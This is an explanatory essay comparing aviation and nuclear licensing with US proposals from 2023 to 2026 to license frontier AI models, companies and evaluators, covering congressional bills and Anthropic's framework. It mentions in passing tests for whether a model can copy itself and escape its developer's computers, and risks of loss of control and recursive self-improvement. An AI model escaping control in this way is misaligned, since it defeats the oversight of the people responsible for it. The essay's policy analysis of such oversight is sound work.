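# Licensing AI models, companies and practitioners on the pattern of aviation and nuclear power

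## How aviation and nuclear power license machines, organizations and people

AI licensing would require the makers of the most capable artificial intelligence systems to get official permission before they build or release them. Politicians, researchers and some AI companies have proposed versions of it since 2023, often citing civil aviation and nuclear power, where such permission is routine. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses aircraft, the companies that build and fly them, and pilots. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, the companies that run them, and the staff at the controls.

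Both agencies issue several kinds of approval rather than one all-purpose license. A scheduled airline flight requires six, divided among the manufacturer, the owner, the airline and the crew. A proposal to license AI "like aircraft" is therefore largely undefined until it specifies which approval to copy. The rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR), the compiled regulations of US agencies. Aviation is in Title 14 and nuclear power is in Title 10, and each title is divided into numbered parts.

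### License, certificate, registration, audit

A license is government permission that a person or company must have before starting an activity. Acting without one is illegal even if no harm results. The burden of proof is on the applicant, so a reactor stays off until the company shows that it is safe, and the government does not have to prove that it is dangerous. A license also lets the government keep control after the activity starts, because the agency can attach conditions, carry out inspections, and suspend or revoke the license.

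A certificate is an official finding that a product, an organization or a person meets a stated standard. Many products carry voluntary certificates, but a certificate works as a license when a statute forbids an activity to anyone who lacks one, as US federal law does for aircraft, airlines and pilots. The label makes little legal difference, because the Administrative Procedure Act, the general US law on how agencies must act, defines "license" to include permits, certificates, approvals and other forms of permission. A bill that requires a "certificate" before a company may release an AI model would therefore create a license, and holders would get the usual protections, such as notice before the agency revokes it.

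Registration puts a person or thing on a government list, along with whatever information the law requires. The registrar checks that the entry is complete and the applicant is eligible, but does not judge safety. A government with a register knows who is active, whom to question and where to send inspectors. An aircraft's tail number, for example, marks its entry in a registry under Part 47. Flying an unregistered aircraft is illegal, but registration does not establish that an aircraft is airworthy.

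An auditor checks an organization's records and practices against a stated standard, usually while the activity is already under way, and reports the findings. A government can make audits compulsory or publish the results, but it needs a separate power to stop the activity. If an auditor finds a serious fault and there is no license to suspend, the government is left with fines, a court order or persuasion.

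### One airliner, from drawings to departure

An airliner first needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of its design. Any interested person may apply under Part 21 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*), but in practice the manufacturer does. It submits test reports, calculations and the type design, meaning the drawings, specifications, materials and manufacturing processes that define the aircraft. It must show compliance with every applicable standard (for airliners, mostly those of Part 25) and certify in writing that it has done so. The FAA may run any inspection or flight test it needs. Reliability flights alone take at least 300 hours if the turbine engines are of a type new to certificated aircraft, and 150 hours otherwise.

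Once the FAA finds that the design is proper, performs properly and meets the minimum standards, the applicant has a right to the certificate. The statute, in OpenJurist's *49 U.S.C. § 44704*, provides that the agency "shall issue" it. The FAA has no general power to refuse because officials dislike the company or see no need for another airliner. A licensing law under which the regulator "may" approve a product gives the regulator much more discretion, though the two kinds of law can look alike in a summary.

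A type certificate normally lasts until the holder surrenders it or the FAA suspends, revokes or terminates it. The holder can sell it or let another firm build under it. The holder's continuing duties include reporting engine failures, certain fires and other listed faults within 24 hours of determining that they have occurred. The holder also needs a new certificate for any change so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate the design more or less from scratch.

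The holder of an approved design normally also needs a production certificate to build it in quantity. Under the eCFR's *§ 21.141 Issuance*, the FAA issues this certificate after finding that the applicant complies with the requirements of subpart G of Part 21. The statutory test is whether the duplicates will conform to the type certificate. The FAA examines the factory and its quality system, so the certificate concerns every aircraft the factory has yet to make.

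Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate. The registered owner applies, and the FAA must find that the aircraft conforms to its type certificate and is in condition for safe operation. Section 21.183 entitles a new aircraft from a certificated factory to this certificate without further proof, though the FAA keeps the right to inspect it. The FAA therefore relies mainly on its approval of the factory, backed by a penalty of up to $1 million for each nonconforming aircraft a manufacturer knowingly presents. Jack Devanney, an outspoken critic of the NRC who holds up the FAA as a better model, writes that the FAA certifies a design and a factory but "not each aircraft", and that an FAA employee has almost certainly never inspected the last 737 his reader flew on. This is closer to the truth about practice than about the law, since the statute requires a certificate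 for every aircraft.

A company that wants to fly passengers or cargo for hire needs an air carrier certificate under Part 119, even if its aircraft are airworthy. For this certificate, the FAA judges the company, mainly on whether it has the equipment and ability to operate safely. Scheduled airlines then operate under Part 121.

Part 61 governs pilot certificates, and airline pilots need the highest grade, the airline transport pilot certificate. Pilots also need a type rating to fly a jet, which is an endorsement for that type of aircraft, so a captain rated only for the Airbus A320 may not command a Boeing 737. The FAA can reexamine the holder of any of these certificates at any time and suspend or revoke the certificate, subject to appeal.

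### One reactor, from design to control room

Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia was the first US reactor to operate under the newer of the NRC's two main licensing routes. The older route, in Part 50 of Title 10, has two steps. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*, a company first applies for a construction permit with a safety analysis covering the design, the site and hypothetical accidents. NRC staff review the population, geology and water around the site, the plant's response to accidents, its discharges, its emergency plans and the company's technical qualifications to run it. Later the company submits a final safety analysis and applies for an operating license. A drawback of this route is that the NRC decides on the operating license after construction has begun.

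In 1989 the NRC added Part 52 to make the process more predictable. A reactor vendor can now have a standard design certified without specifying a site. After review and public comment, the NRC certifies the design by regulation, adding it as an appendix to Part 52. Westinghouse obtained a certification for its AP1000 reactor in 2006 and an amended one in 2011. A power company can then apply for a combined license, which covers both construction and operation. Under the eCFR's *Combined Licenses*, the application can use a certified design but does not have to. If it does, the NRC does not reopen the questions that the certification settled.

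Vogtle's operator and owners received their combined license in February 2012, but the operator could not load fuel into Unit 3 until the NRC found, in August 2022, that the unit met all the acceptance criteria in the license. A combined license lists inspections, tests and analyses, each with its own criteria, that the company must complete to show that it built the plant it described.

The people in the control room hold operator or senior operator licenses under Part 55, and Part 50 requires the company to keep a licensed operator at the controls whenever the reactor runs. These licenses are narrower than a pilot's. Each is for a particular facility, and the employer must certify that the applicant is trained and needs the license. The license ends when the holder leaves that employer, whereas a pilot who changes airlines keeps the pilot certificate.

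The NRC is changing its licensing rules, so a drafter who copies "the nuclear model" from a description written before 2026 may copy rules that are being replaced. Executive Order 14300, of May 2025, directed the NRC to speed up licensing. Part 53, a third route open to all reactor types, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. It is optional, and Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes it as less prescriptive than Parts 50 and 52, which remain available. In September the agency proposed, among other changes, dropping the expiry date for standard design approvals (a more limited form of approval than design certification) and loosening the licensing of control-room staff (Hale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). In November it narrowed the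 work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent expert body that used to review every application to build or run a plant. The committee's reviews will now concentrate on novel designs and other safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

### The two systems side by side

| Layer | Approval and legal basis | Who applies | What the agency checks | What it can revoke or change |
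|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design, aviation | Type certificate (14 CFR Part 21, subpart B) | Any interested person; in practice the manufacturer | Drawings, analyses and test aircraft against airworthiness standards | The type certificate, on which every copy depends |
| Design, nuclear | Design certification (10 CFR Part 52, subpart B); optional | Usually the reactor vendor | An essentially complete plant design, without a site | The certifying regulation, on limited grounds |
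| Individual unit, aviation | Airworthiness certificate (14 CFR Part 21, subpart H) | The registered owner | Conformity to the type certificate; condition for safe operation | The certificate of that one aircraft |
| Individual unit, nuclear | Construction permit and operating license (10 CFR Part 50), or combined license (Part 52, subpart C) | The company that will build and run the plant | Site, design, accident analysis, emergency plans and the finished plant | The permit or license for that reactor |
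| Organization, aviation | Production certificate (14 CFR Part 21, subpart G); air carrier certificate (Part 119) | The manufacturer; the airline | The factory's quality system; the airline's ability to operate safely | Either certificate, separately |
| Organization, nuclear | The same permit or license as for the reactor | The same company | Its technical and financial qualifications and its quality assurance program | The same permit or license |
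| Person, aviation | Pilot certificate and type rating (14 CFR Part 61) | The pilot | Knowledge, experience and skill, in general and on the type | The certificate or the rating |
| Person, nuclear | Operator or senior operator license (10 CFR Part 55) | The individual, with the employer's backing | Health, knowledge and skill at that facility | The individual's license |

The rows for nuclear units and organizations list the same document, which is the main structural difference between the two systems. Aviation regulators approve a design once, approve a factory, and then allow copies to go to any qualified airline in the country. Nuclear regulators issue the central license to a named company for one plant on one site. Design certification has brought nuclear licensing somewhat closer to the aviation pattern, but a company with a certified design still needs a license for each plant.

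Nuclear regulators have practical reasons to review each site as well as the design. Unlike an airliner, which leaves the factory complete and flies everywhere, a large reactor is built on its site, and the consequences of an accident depend on the ground under it and the people around it. Devanney nevertheless thinks the NRC should stop making site decisions. He would have it test full-scale prototypes against fixed pass/fail criteria and attach limits to the design, such as the earthquake acceleration it can withstand. He would leave decisions about each plant to its owner and the local government. His scheme depends on being able to deliberately put a full-size reactor through its worst accidents, as engine makers release a fan blade at full power to check that the casing contains it.

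The NRC's proposed licensing for microreactors is closer to aircraft licensing, which suggests that some of the difference between the two industries comes from the product. Microreactors are small enough to be built in a factory and delivered by truck or ship, and Orrick's *NRC Proposes New Framework to Enable High-Volume Microreactor Deployment* (2026) contrasts fleets of them with plants that the NRC licenses as one-off projects. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) explains that under the proposed Part 57, a single application could cover any number of operating licenses for reactors of essentially the same design, at one or more sites. The executive order, as quoted by the NRC, went further and raised the question of how far "general licenses" might cover such reactors. A general license authorizes everyone who meets its terms, without an individual application.

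The FAA has changed the rules on products after approving them, although Devanney also credits it with never doing so. Applicants work to the standards in force on the date they apply, but a 2001 special regulation at the start of Part 21 required holders of existing type certificates for large turbine airplanes to review their fuel tank systems, design any necessary changes and write new maintenance instructions, in most cases by December 2002. The NRC may change a certified design only if it finds that the design failed the rules in force when the agency certified it, or that public health and safety require the change. Both systems give license holders some stability but let the regulator reopen an approval when a danger comes to light.

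### Why there are several layers

Each approval catches faults that the others would miss. The engineers who review a type design work from drawings and a handful of test aircraft, so they cannot know about a badly drilled hole in the four-hundredth copy, which the factory's quality system is meant to catch. Inspectors at the factory cannot tell whether an airline will skimp on maintenance six years later, and an airline's manuals do not prove that a given first officer can land in a crosswind. Faults also differ in how many aircraft they affect, since a design error is in every aircraft of the type, while an incompetent pilot endangers one flight at a time.

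Separate approvals also let the FAA act against only the party at fault. It can take away one pilot's certificate without grounding the airline, or ground an airline without affecting other carriers that use the same aircraft. In nuclear power, however, the reactor and the company share a license, so revoking it over bad management also shuts the plant and cuts off its electricity. For lesser faults, the NRC can issue fines and orders.

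Layers of licensing work only if information passes between them. A type certificate includes operating limitations, and its holder must give each owner instructions for keeping the aircraft airworthy. Pilots and mechanics rely on these documents because they have no other way to learn about the design. Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the nose down without a command from the crew, and left it out of the pilots' manuals. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The aircraft was certified and the crews were licensed, but communication between those two layers had failed. Under a 2020 amendment to the statute, manufacturers must disclose to the FAA any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, and the flight manual must describe it. Each knowing violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The FAA must also revoke the airline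 transport pilot certificate of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement about such a system on a manufacturer's behalf.

How much the whole licensing structure improves safety is harder to establish than its admirers suggest. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal to regulate AI models on the FAA's pattern, calls the FAA process remarkably successful, citing two deaths in US commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. Then, in January 2025, a collision near Washington killed all 64 people aboard a regional jet and three in an Army helicopter. The record is still very good, but better engines, accident investigation and the threat of commercial ruin for makers of unsafe aircraft also made flying safer. Devanney, who praises the FAA's methods, doubts that its regulation did much for safety. The aviation record shows that an industry can thrive and become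 safe under layered licensing, but not how much the licenses contributed.

### The AI terms

An AI model of the kind discussed here starts as a very large set of numbers with no useful content. During training, a developer's computers use enormous amounts of data to adjust those numbers until the model performs well. The final numbers, called weights, and the code to run them make up the model. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run it.

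A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached. *Certified Safe* uses nearly the same definition. A model can stop being a frontier model without changing, when more capable models appear. The companies that train frontier models are called frontier developers, or labs. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, roughly equivalent to a test flight for an aircraft design.

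Deployment means making a model available for use. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) focus on internal deployment, in which a system is available only to the organization that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, and some never to be deployed externally. They also distinguish the model from the AI system, which includes things like prompts and the databases the model consults, because these strongly influence what it can do.

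The aviation and nuclear systems fit AI unevenly. Aviation's production and airworthiness certificates exist to catch differences between copies of a design, but copies of a model's weights are exact, so these certificates would be of little use for the weights themselves. The differences lie in the systems that people build around the weights. A lab that publishes its weights resembles a manufacturer whose aircraft go to operators it will never meet. If it instead keeps them on servers it controls and sells access, it is designer, builder and operator in one, and the nuclear pattern of a single license for a named company running a particular installation seems to fit better.

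Aviation and nuclear power also differ in when a company first needs permission. A company needs no permission to design an airliner, and it can fly a prototype under an experimental certificate long before it has a type certificate. A nuclear company needs the NRC's approval before it builds. *Certified Safe* takes its procedure mainly from the FAA, but it would require the regulator's authorization before training starts on any model above a set amount of computation, which is closer to a nuclear construction permit. It would require this because a trained model can do harm before any customer sees it, since the developer may already be using it or a thief may have copied the weights.

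## Whom the AI proposals would license, from 2023 to 2026

*Certified Safe* is more specific than most proposals to license AI about when a developer must ask permission. In a summary of such proposals, "license" may mean a permit for a model, for the company that made it, or for the firm that tests it. To tell the proposals apart, a reader has to find who must hold the license, what act is illegal without it, and who can refuse to grant it.

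Licensing laws and laws that only let the government block a release have different effects when the agency does not act. Suppose a company finishes a model, sends its test results to the government and hears nothing. Under a licensing law, it has to keep waiting. Under a blocking law, it can go ahead, and an official who objects has to act in time and be ready to defend the order in court. An agency that is slow, short of staff or undecided therefore delays the company under licensing, but under a blocking law it leaves the public exposed to any risks from the model.

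Powers to block AI models, which can be drastic but are not licenses, have become popular in Congress. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a House bill of July 2026 that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would combine a blocking power with a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm) and override state AI laws.

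### The Senate hearing of May 2023

Licensing became a mainstream idea in Washington on May 16, 2023, at a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier. Senator John Kennedy asked the three witnesses what rules they would write. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, both wanted a new agency.

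Altman wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and to revoke the license of anyone who broke its safety standards. Those standards would include tests that a model had to pass before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. Independent experts would audit models for compliance. In his written testimony, Altman asked the government only to consider licensing or registration requirements for developing and releasing models above some level of capability, and he did not distinguish between licensing and registration.

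An "effort" could be a company, a project or a single training run. If the company holds the license, the agency can stop everything the company does by revoking it, much as the FAA can ground an airline. If each training run needs a license, the company has to apply again for every new model. Altman's answer reads most naturally as a company license plus a product test, roughly equivalent to an air carrier certificate and a type certificate.

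Marcus based his proposal on drug regulation instead. He asked for a safety review before wide deployment, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out, because he thought somebody should look at a product before it goes to a hundred million people. He also wanted an agency that would keep monitoring products after release and could recall them. Under this proposal, a model would need permission for wide release, but a company could apparently train any model and try it on a small group without asking.

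Both men wanted an agency that could refuse approval, but they differed on what should need it. The other witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, saw no need for a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology itself.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Senators Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, announced a framework for an AI law on September 8, 2023. The text from Blumenthal's office has five headings, the first of which proposes a licensing regime under an independent oversight body.

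The paragraph under it would require any company that develops "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, to register with the oversight body. The next sentence turns to licensing without explaining how it relates to registration. To be licensed, developers would have to register information about their models and maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and reporting harmful incidents.

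The oversight body could audit companies seeking licenses. It would cooperate with other enforcers, and the senators suggested considering enforcement powers for state attorneys general as well. It would also report on technical developments and economic effects, such as effects on jobs. Its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules to prevent the industry from capturing the agency.

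None of the other headings contains a license:

- Legal accountability: the oversight body and private plaintiffs could take AI companies to court over harms. Congress would make clear that Section 230, which shields online platforms from liability for what their users post, does not apply to AI.
- National security: export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries.
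- Transparency: developers would disclose essential facts about training data, accuracy and safety, users would get notice that they were dealing with AI, and the oversight body would run a public database of models and incidents.
- Consumers and children: people would have a right to notice and human review when AI makes important decisions about them, and generative AI involving children would face strict limits.

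On a strict reading, the company holds the license and the model is listed in a register. All the conditions concern the company's programs. A developer with an excellent testing program would meet the testing condition even if its models did badly in the tests, because the senators set no result that a model had to reach. They also did not say what would be illegal without a license. Anyone turning the paragraph into a statute would have to decide whether it was training a model, selling one or simply being in the business.

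Other people's accounts of the framework also mixed licensing models with licensing companies. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University responded by quoting its executive director's testimony about an agency "to license AI software", then discussed licensing firms in the next sentence. Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at Covington, accurately reported that companies would register and that licensing would include information on the model, but it did not make clear what would be licensed.

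The framework is a statement of principles with no legal force. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of 2023. The two senators' bill on frontier models, introduced two years later, did not include a licensing requirement.

### Permission to train and permission to release

Two months before the framework, Markus Anderljung and more than twenty co-authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which separates two licenses that the senators combined. A developer would need a development license to create a new frontier model and a deployment license to make it widely available.

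The paper compared the deployment license to drug regulation, under which a company may not sell a drug until it has been properly tested. The developer would get and keep the license by showing that it complied with a set of safety standards. This is the more familiar arrangement, and it has the advantage of giving the regulator a finished model to examine.

The argument for a development license, which *Certified Safe* repeated in 2024, is that waiting until deployment may be too late. But an agency that decides before training has no model to test. It can only judge the developer's security, its plans and perhaps the results from its earlier models. A development license is therefore largely a judgment about a company, even if it is issued for a particular model. The NRC is in a similar position when it issues a construction permit, but it has a reactor design to review, whereas a large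 training run can produce abilities that its designers did not predict.

Anderljung and colleagues did not call for either license immediately. They thought licensing made sense only for the highest-risk activities, where weaker rules looked inadequate. They also thought it could burden developers of the systems that existed in 2023 more than the risk justified. They discussed milder options too, including voluntary certification and a supervisor who punishes violations afterward.

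A bill that simply requires "a license for advanced AI" could mean a license to develop a model or a license to deploy one, and the choice affects what oversight applies between training and release. If only deployment requires a license, a company can use a new model internally for months, including to write software and do research, without asking anyone's permission. If only development requires one, the company gets permission before anybody knows what the model can do, and nobody has to review that decision once the model's capabilities are known.

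### A ban on release without testing

The politics then turned against licensing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a dramatic shift from the time when OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models. The federal government came to worry more about overregulation and opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. The remaining agreement was mostly about companies writing and publishing their own safety frameworks.

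Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on September 29, 2025. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy within 90 days of becoming law. Anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies a sufficiently large AI system would have to take part. On request, they would have to give the program what it needs, which could include the code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy such a system without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

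The program resembles licensing, but the bill gives the Secretary of Energy no power to forbid deployment because of what the tests found. The program would test a system, using experts as skilled as sophisticated attackers, and give the developer a formal report on the risks. The bill sets no score that the system must reach. A developer that cooperated fully and received a report of severe risks could release the system the next day. To prevent that, the Secretary would have to persuade the company to hold back or ask Congress to act.

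The bill may implicitly give the department power to delay a model's release. It requires developers to "participate in the program" but does not define participation or specify when it is complete. If the department kept asking for more material, a cautious company might feel unable to deploy, and a less cautious one might go to court. This is too important to leave to litigation, so Congress should either grant the power explicitly or state when a developer has done enough.

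The ban does not cover internal use, because the bill defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, which includes publishing the weights. The participation duty starts earlier and applies to anyone who takes steps to begin a training run. A developer could therefore have to deal with the department before its system existed, though it would not need permission to train.

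S. 2938 would require the Secretary to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, with recommendations on standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. The program would also work on options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence, up to and including nationalization. It would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The two senators who introduced the bill had called for licensing in 2023 and were now proposing to gather evidence on whether to require it. That was a retreat, but a defensible one given how little the government then knew about testing these systems. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day they introduced it and has not become law.

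### Anthropic's framework and the comparison with the FAA

In June 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a proposal for regulating companies like itself, alongside an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In the essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that transparency rules were right for 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take, but that binding rules are now needed. He compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and wants regulation modeled on agencies like the FAA. Models would go through technical testing and auditing, and their release "should be blocked or reversed" if they did not meet high safety standards.

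These three products fall under two different kinds of law. A new airliner or drug needs government approval before it goes into general use, but American carmakers certify their own cars to federal safety standards, and the government can test cars already on sale and order recalls. "Blocked or reversed" could describe either system, so the comparison leaves unclear whether a developer would have to wait for permission.

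In its details, the framework is much closer to car regulation. Anthropic (2026) would place duties on developers above certain thresholds of training computation and of revenue or research spending. These developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each significantly more capable model, and assess their overall risk at least every six months. They would also report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days, secure their model weights against theft, and bring in an independent evaluator. Each year, the developer would certify to an agency that it had complied with its own safety framework, and it would face civil penalties if it materially misrepresented the facts.

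At no point does the developer have to ask permission. Anthropic does think that there should ultimately be some way to "block or deter" dangerous deployments, but it offers the mechanism as a set of options for legislators. In the main one, an agency reviews the developer's documents and can act if it finds one of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
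- The evaluator was not qualified or not sufficiently disinterested.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further deployments until the developer had fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. The ban is aimed at the company, so in effect it suspends a company license that the developer never had to obtain.

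Anthropic also lists ways to restrain the agency, some of them severe. Legislators could make it go to court for every remedy, with faster procedures for imminent dangers. They could also forbid it to act on its own assessment of risk and confine it to the four violations. The agency then could not stop a model that the developer and the evaluator had both called safe, provided the paperwork was in order, even if its own experts were alarmed. That would depart from the FAA model, in which a manufacturer gets no type certificate until the FAA makes the finding itself. There are respectable reasons to limit an AI agency this way, such as the risk of political favoritism, which Amodei wants the law to guard against.

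Anthropic's framework would license only evaluators, and the company recommends only "exploring" that license. In his essay, Amodei welcomes the Trump administration's June 2026 executive order as a step toward a larger role for government and asks for more. He also says the most powerful systems may soon be less like airplanes and more like nuclear materials that could be made into weapons, which would call for more aggressive measures.

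Neither document is legislation. In October *Politico* published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than a bill already before the House and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Hashim favors strong regulation and was writing to criticize, but the episode is a good reason to read the bills a company drafts as well as its essays.

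### The bills of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals on frontier AI before Congress by early December 2026. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and only one would create a licensing regime.

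Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3 in a release carried by Targeted News Service. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, a developer would need approval for an advanced model before releasing it. The approval would therefore apply to the model, which would stay off the market if the agency did nothing. Private independent verification organizations would do the checking.

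Hashim and colleagues add that the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. If so, it would change less for companies than the word "licensing" suggests, and it would help them by giving them the procedural rights that license applicants have under federal law. A company that clears its models with officials informally has little to rely on if the officials change their minds.

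The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of it on November 19. Jacobs's office, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promised civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

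The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for evaluating AI models, hold developers to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight of their work, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

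As described, the SAFE AI Act is a blocking law with binding standards. A company whose model meets the standards does not need the Secretary's approval to release it, and the Secretary has to intervene to stop a release. This is close to licensing, though. If the final text made companies wait for the evaluators to finish and the Secretary to clear the result, the Act would require a license, even if its sponsors called it something else.

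Hashim and colleagues nevertheless rank the SAFE AI Act, not MONITOR, as the strongest of the three. This seems right, because a licensing scheme is only as strict as its standard for granting licenses. An agency that must approve every release but has no firm standard may approve nearly everything, and so may stop fewer releases than an agency with testers on the premises, binding rules and an emergency power. The main weakness they find in the SAFE AI Act is its timetable. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

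The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the bill to the part on frontier oversight in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that had appeared seven weeks earlier.

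The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* would license independent verification organizations rather than AI developers. These organizations would assess whether the methods of the very largest developers were adequate. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licenses and judge whether the organizations' own methods were adequate, and would have to revoke the license of any organization that lost its independence or departed seriously from its approved plan.

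Developers themselves would need no license. Under the July text, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how it decides whether to deploy a model and whether to use it internally. Those decisions remain the developer's. The developer must also hire a third party every year to audit whether it has followed the framework. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and no financial tie to the developer, but it need not be a licensed verification organization, even if the developer also uses a licensed assessor.

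Trahan released a revised version in November. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, reported that it would set a federal floor for AI regulation and add a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains more powerful successors to itself. The floor is a change of direction because it lets states go further. Scott Peters, a cosponsor of the July version, had praised that bill in a release from Congressman Obernolte's office for offering uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". In early December Obernolte had not formally joined the new version, though Trahan was still talking to him. Although the new version lets the government block dangerous models, Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three bills because it has no binding federal safety standards.

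None of these texts is law, and little time remains to pass them. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and bills that it has not passed by then lapse, including S. 2938, which has been pending since 2025. Democrats take control of Congress that month, so Schiff and Trahan have a good chance of a hearing if they introduce their bills again. The wording will probably change in the process.

### The proposals by license holder

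A dash in the table means that the proposal includes no license for that holder, according to its text or to descriptions by its sponsors and reporters. "Blocking" means that the government must act to stop a release.

| Proposal | Model | Company | Evaluator | Individual | Kind of power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May 2023 | Must pass tests before release | Probably, for any large "effort" | — | — | Licensing | Testimony |
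| Marcus, May 2023 | Yes, before wide release | — | — | — | Licensing, plus recall | Testimony |
| *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | Yes, before wide deployment | Possibly, before training | — | — | Licensing, for the highest risks only | Research paper |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, September 2023 | Information goes on a register | Yes, for an unspecified act | — | — | Licensing | Statement of principles |
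| S. 2938, September 2025 | — (developer must join testing) | — | — | — | Condition on release; no power to refuse over test results | Bill referred to committee |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | — | — | Possibly | — | Blocking, as an option | Company proposal |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026; revised November | — | — | Yes | — | Blocking, in the revised version | H.R. 9925 introduced; revised text released |
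| SAFE AI Act, November 2026 | — (must meet federal standards) | — | — (government does the testing) | — | Blocking | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Yes, before release | — | Relies on verification organizations | — | Licensing | Senate bill, announced December 3 |

Few proposals after 2023 would license AI companies. Recent proposals put heavy duties on developers, but they would not require a company to show that it is fit to be in the business, as the FAA requires of airlines and the NRC requires of reactor owners.

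The individual column is empty. Airlines need licensed pilots and reactors need licensed operators, but under all of these proposals an engineer could train a frontier model, and an executive could order its release, without a personal license. A few provisions do concern individuals. Anthropic would have each developer name the corporate officer primarily accountable for its safety framework, but nobody would examine that officer or be able to disqualify them. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a verification organization applying for a license would have to describe its staff's technical qualifications. The organization would hold the license, so an assessor who did poor work could move to another firm and continue assessing.

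## Defining what is certified: weights, system or service

The MONITOR Act, like several of the 2023 proposals, would require approval for a model before its release. But people usually use a product that combines the model's weights with a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message), filters that block some questions and answers, and often tools such as a web browser. A developer can change any of these in an afternoon. Unless a certificate states which parts it covers, nobody can tell whether the product on sale is the one that was approved.

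### How the older regimes fix the object

In aviation, the certified object is largely a set of documents. The type design in Part 21 of the eCFR includes drawings and specifications, the maintenance limits that owners must observe, and any other data inspectors need to compare later aircraft with the approved one. The type certificate adds the operating limitations, the regulations that the FAA found the design to meet, and a data sheet. The FAA's *Type Certificate Data Sheet (TCDS) Notes* (2015) describes this sheet as a concise definition of the product as the original manufacturer builds it. Anyone can look up an airliner's approved engines, weights and speeds on its data sheet.

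The FAA approves a flight manual that sets the crew's limits on such things as weights, speeds, maneuvers and loading, and flying outside those limits is illegal. The FAA therefore approves both the aircraft and how it is operated.

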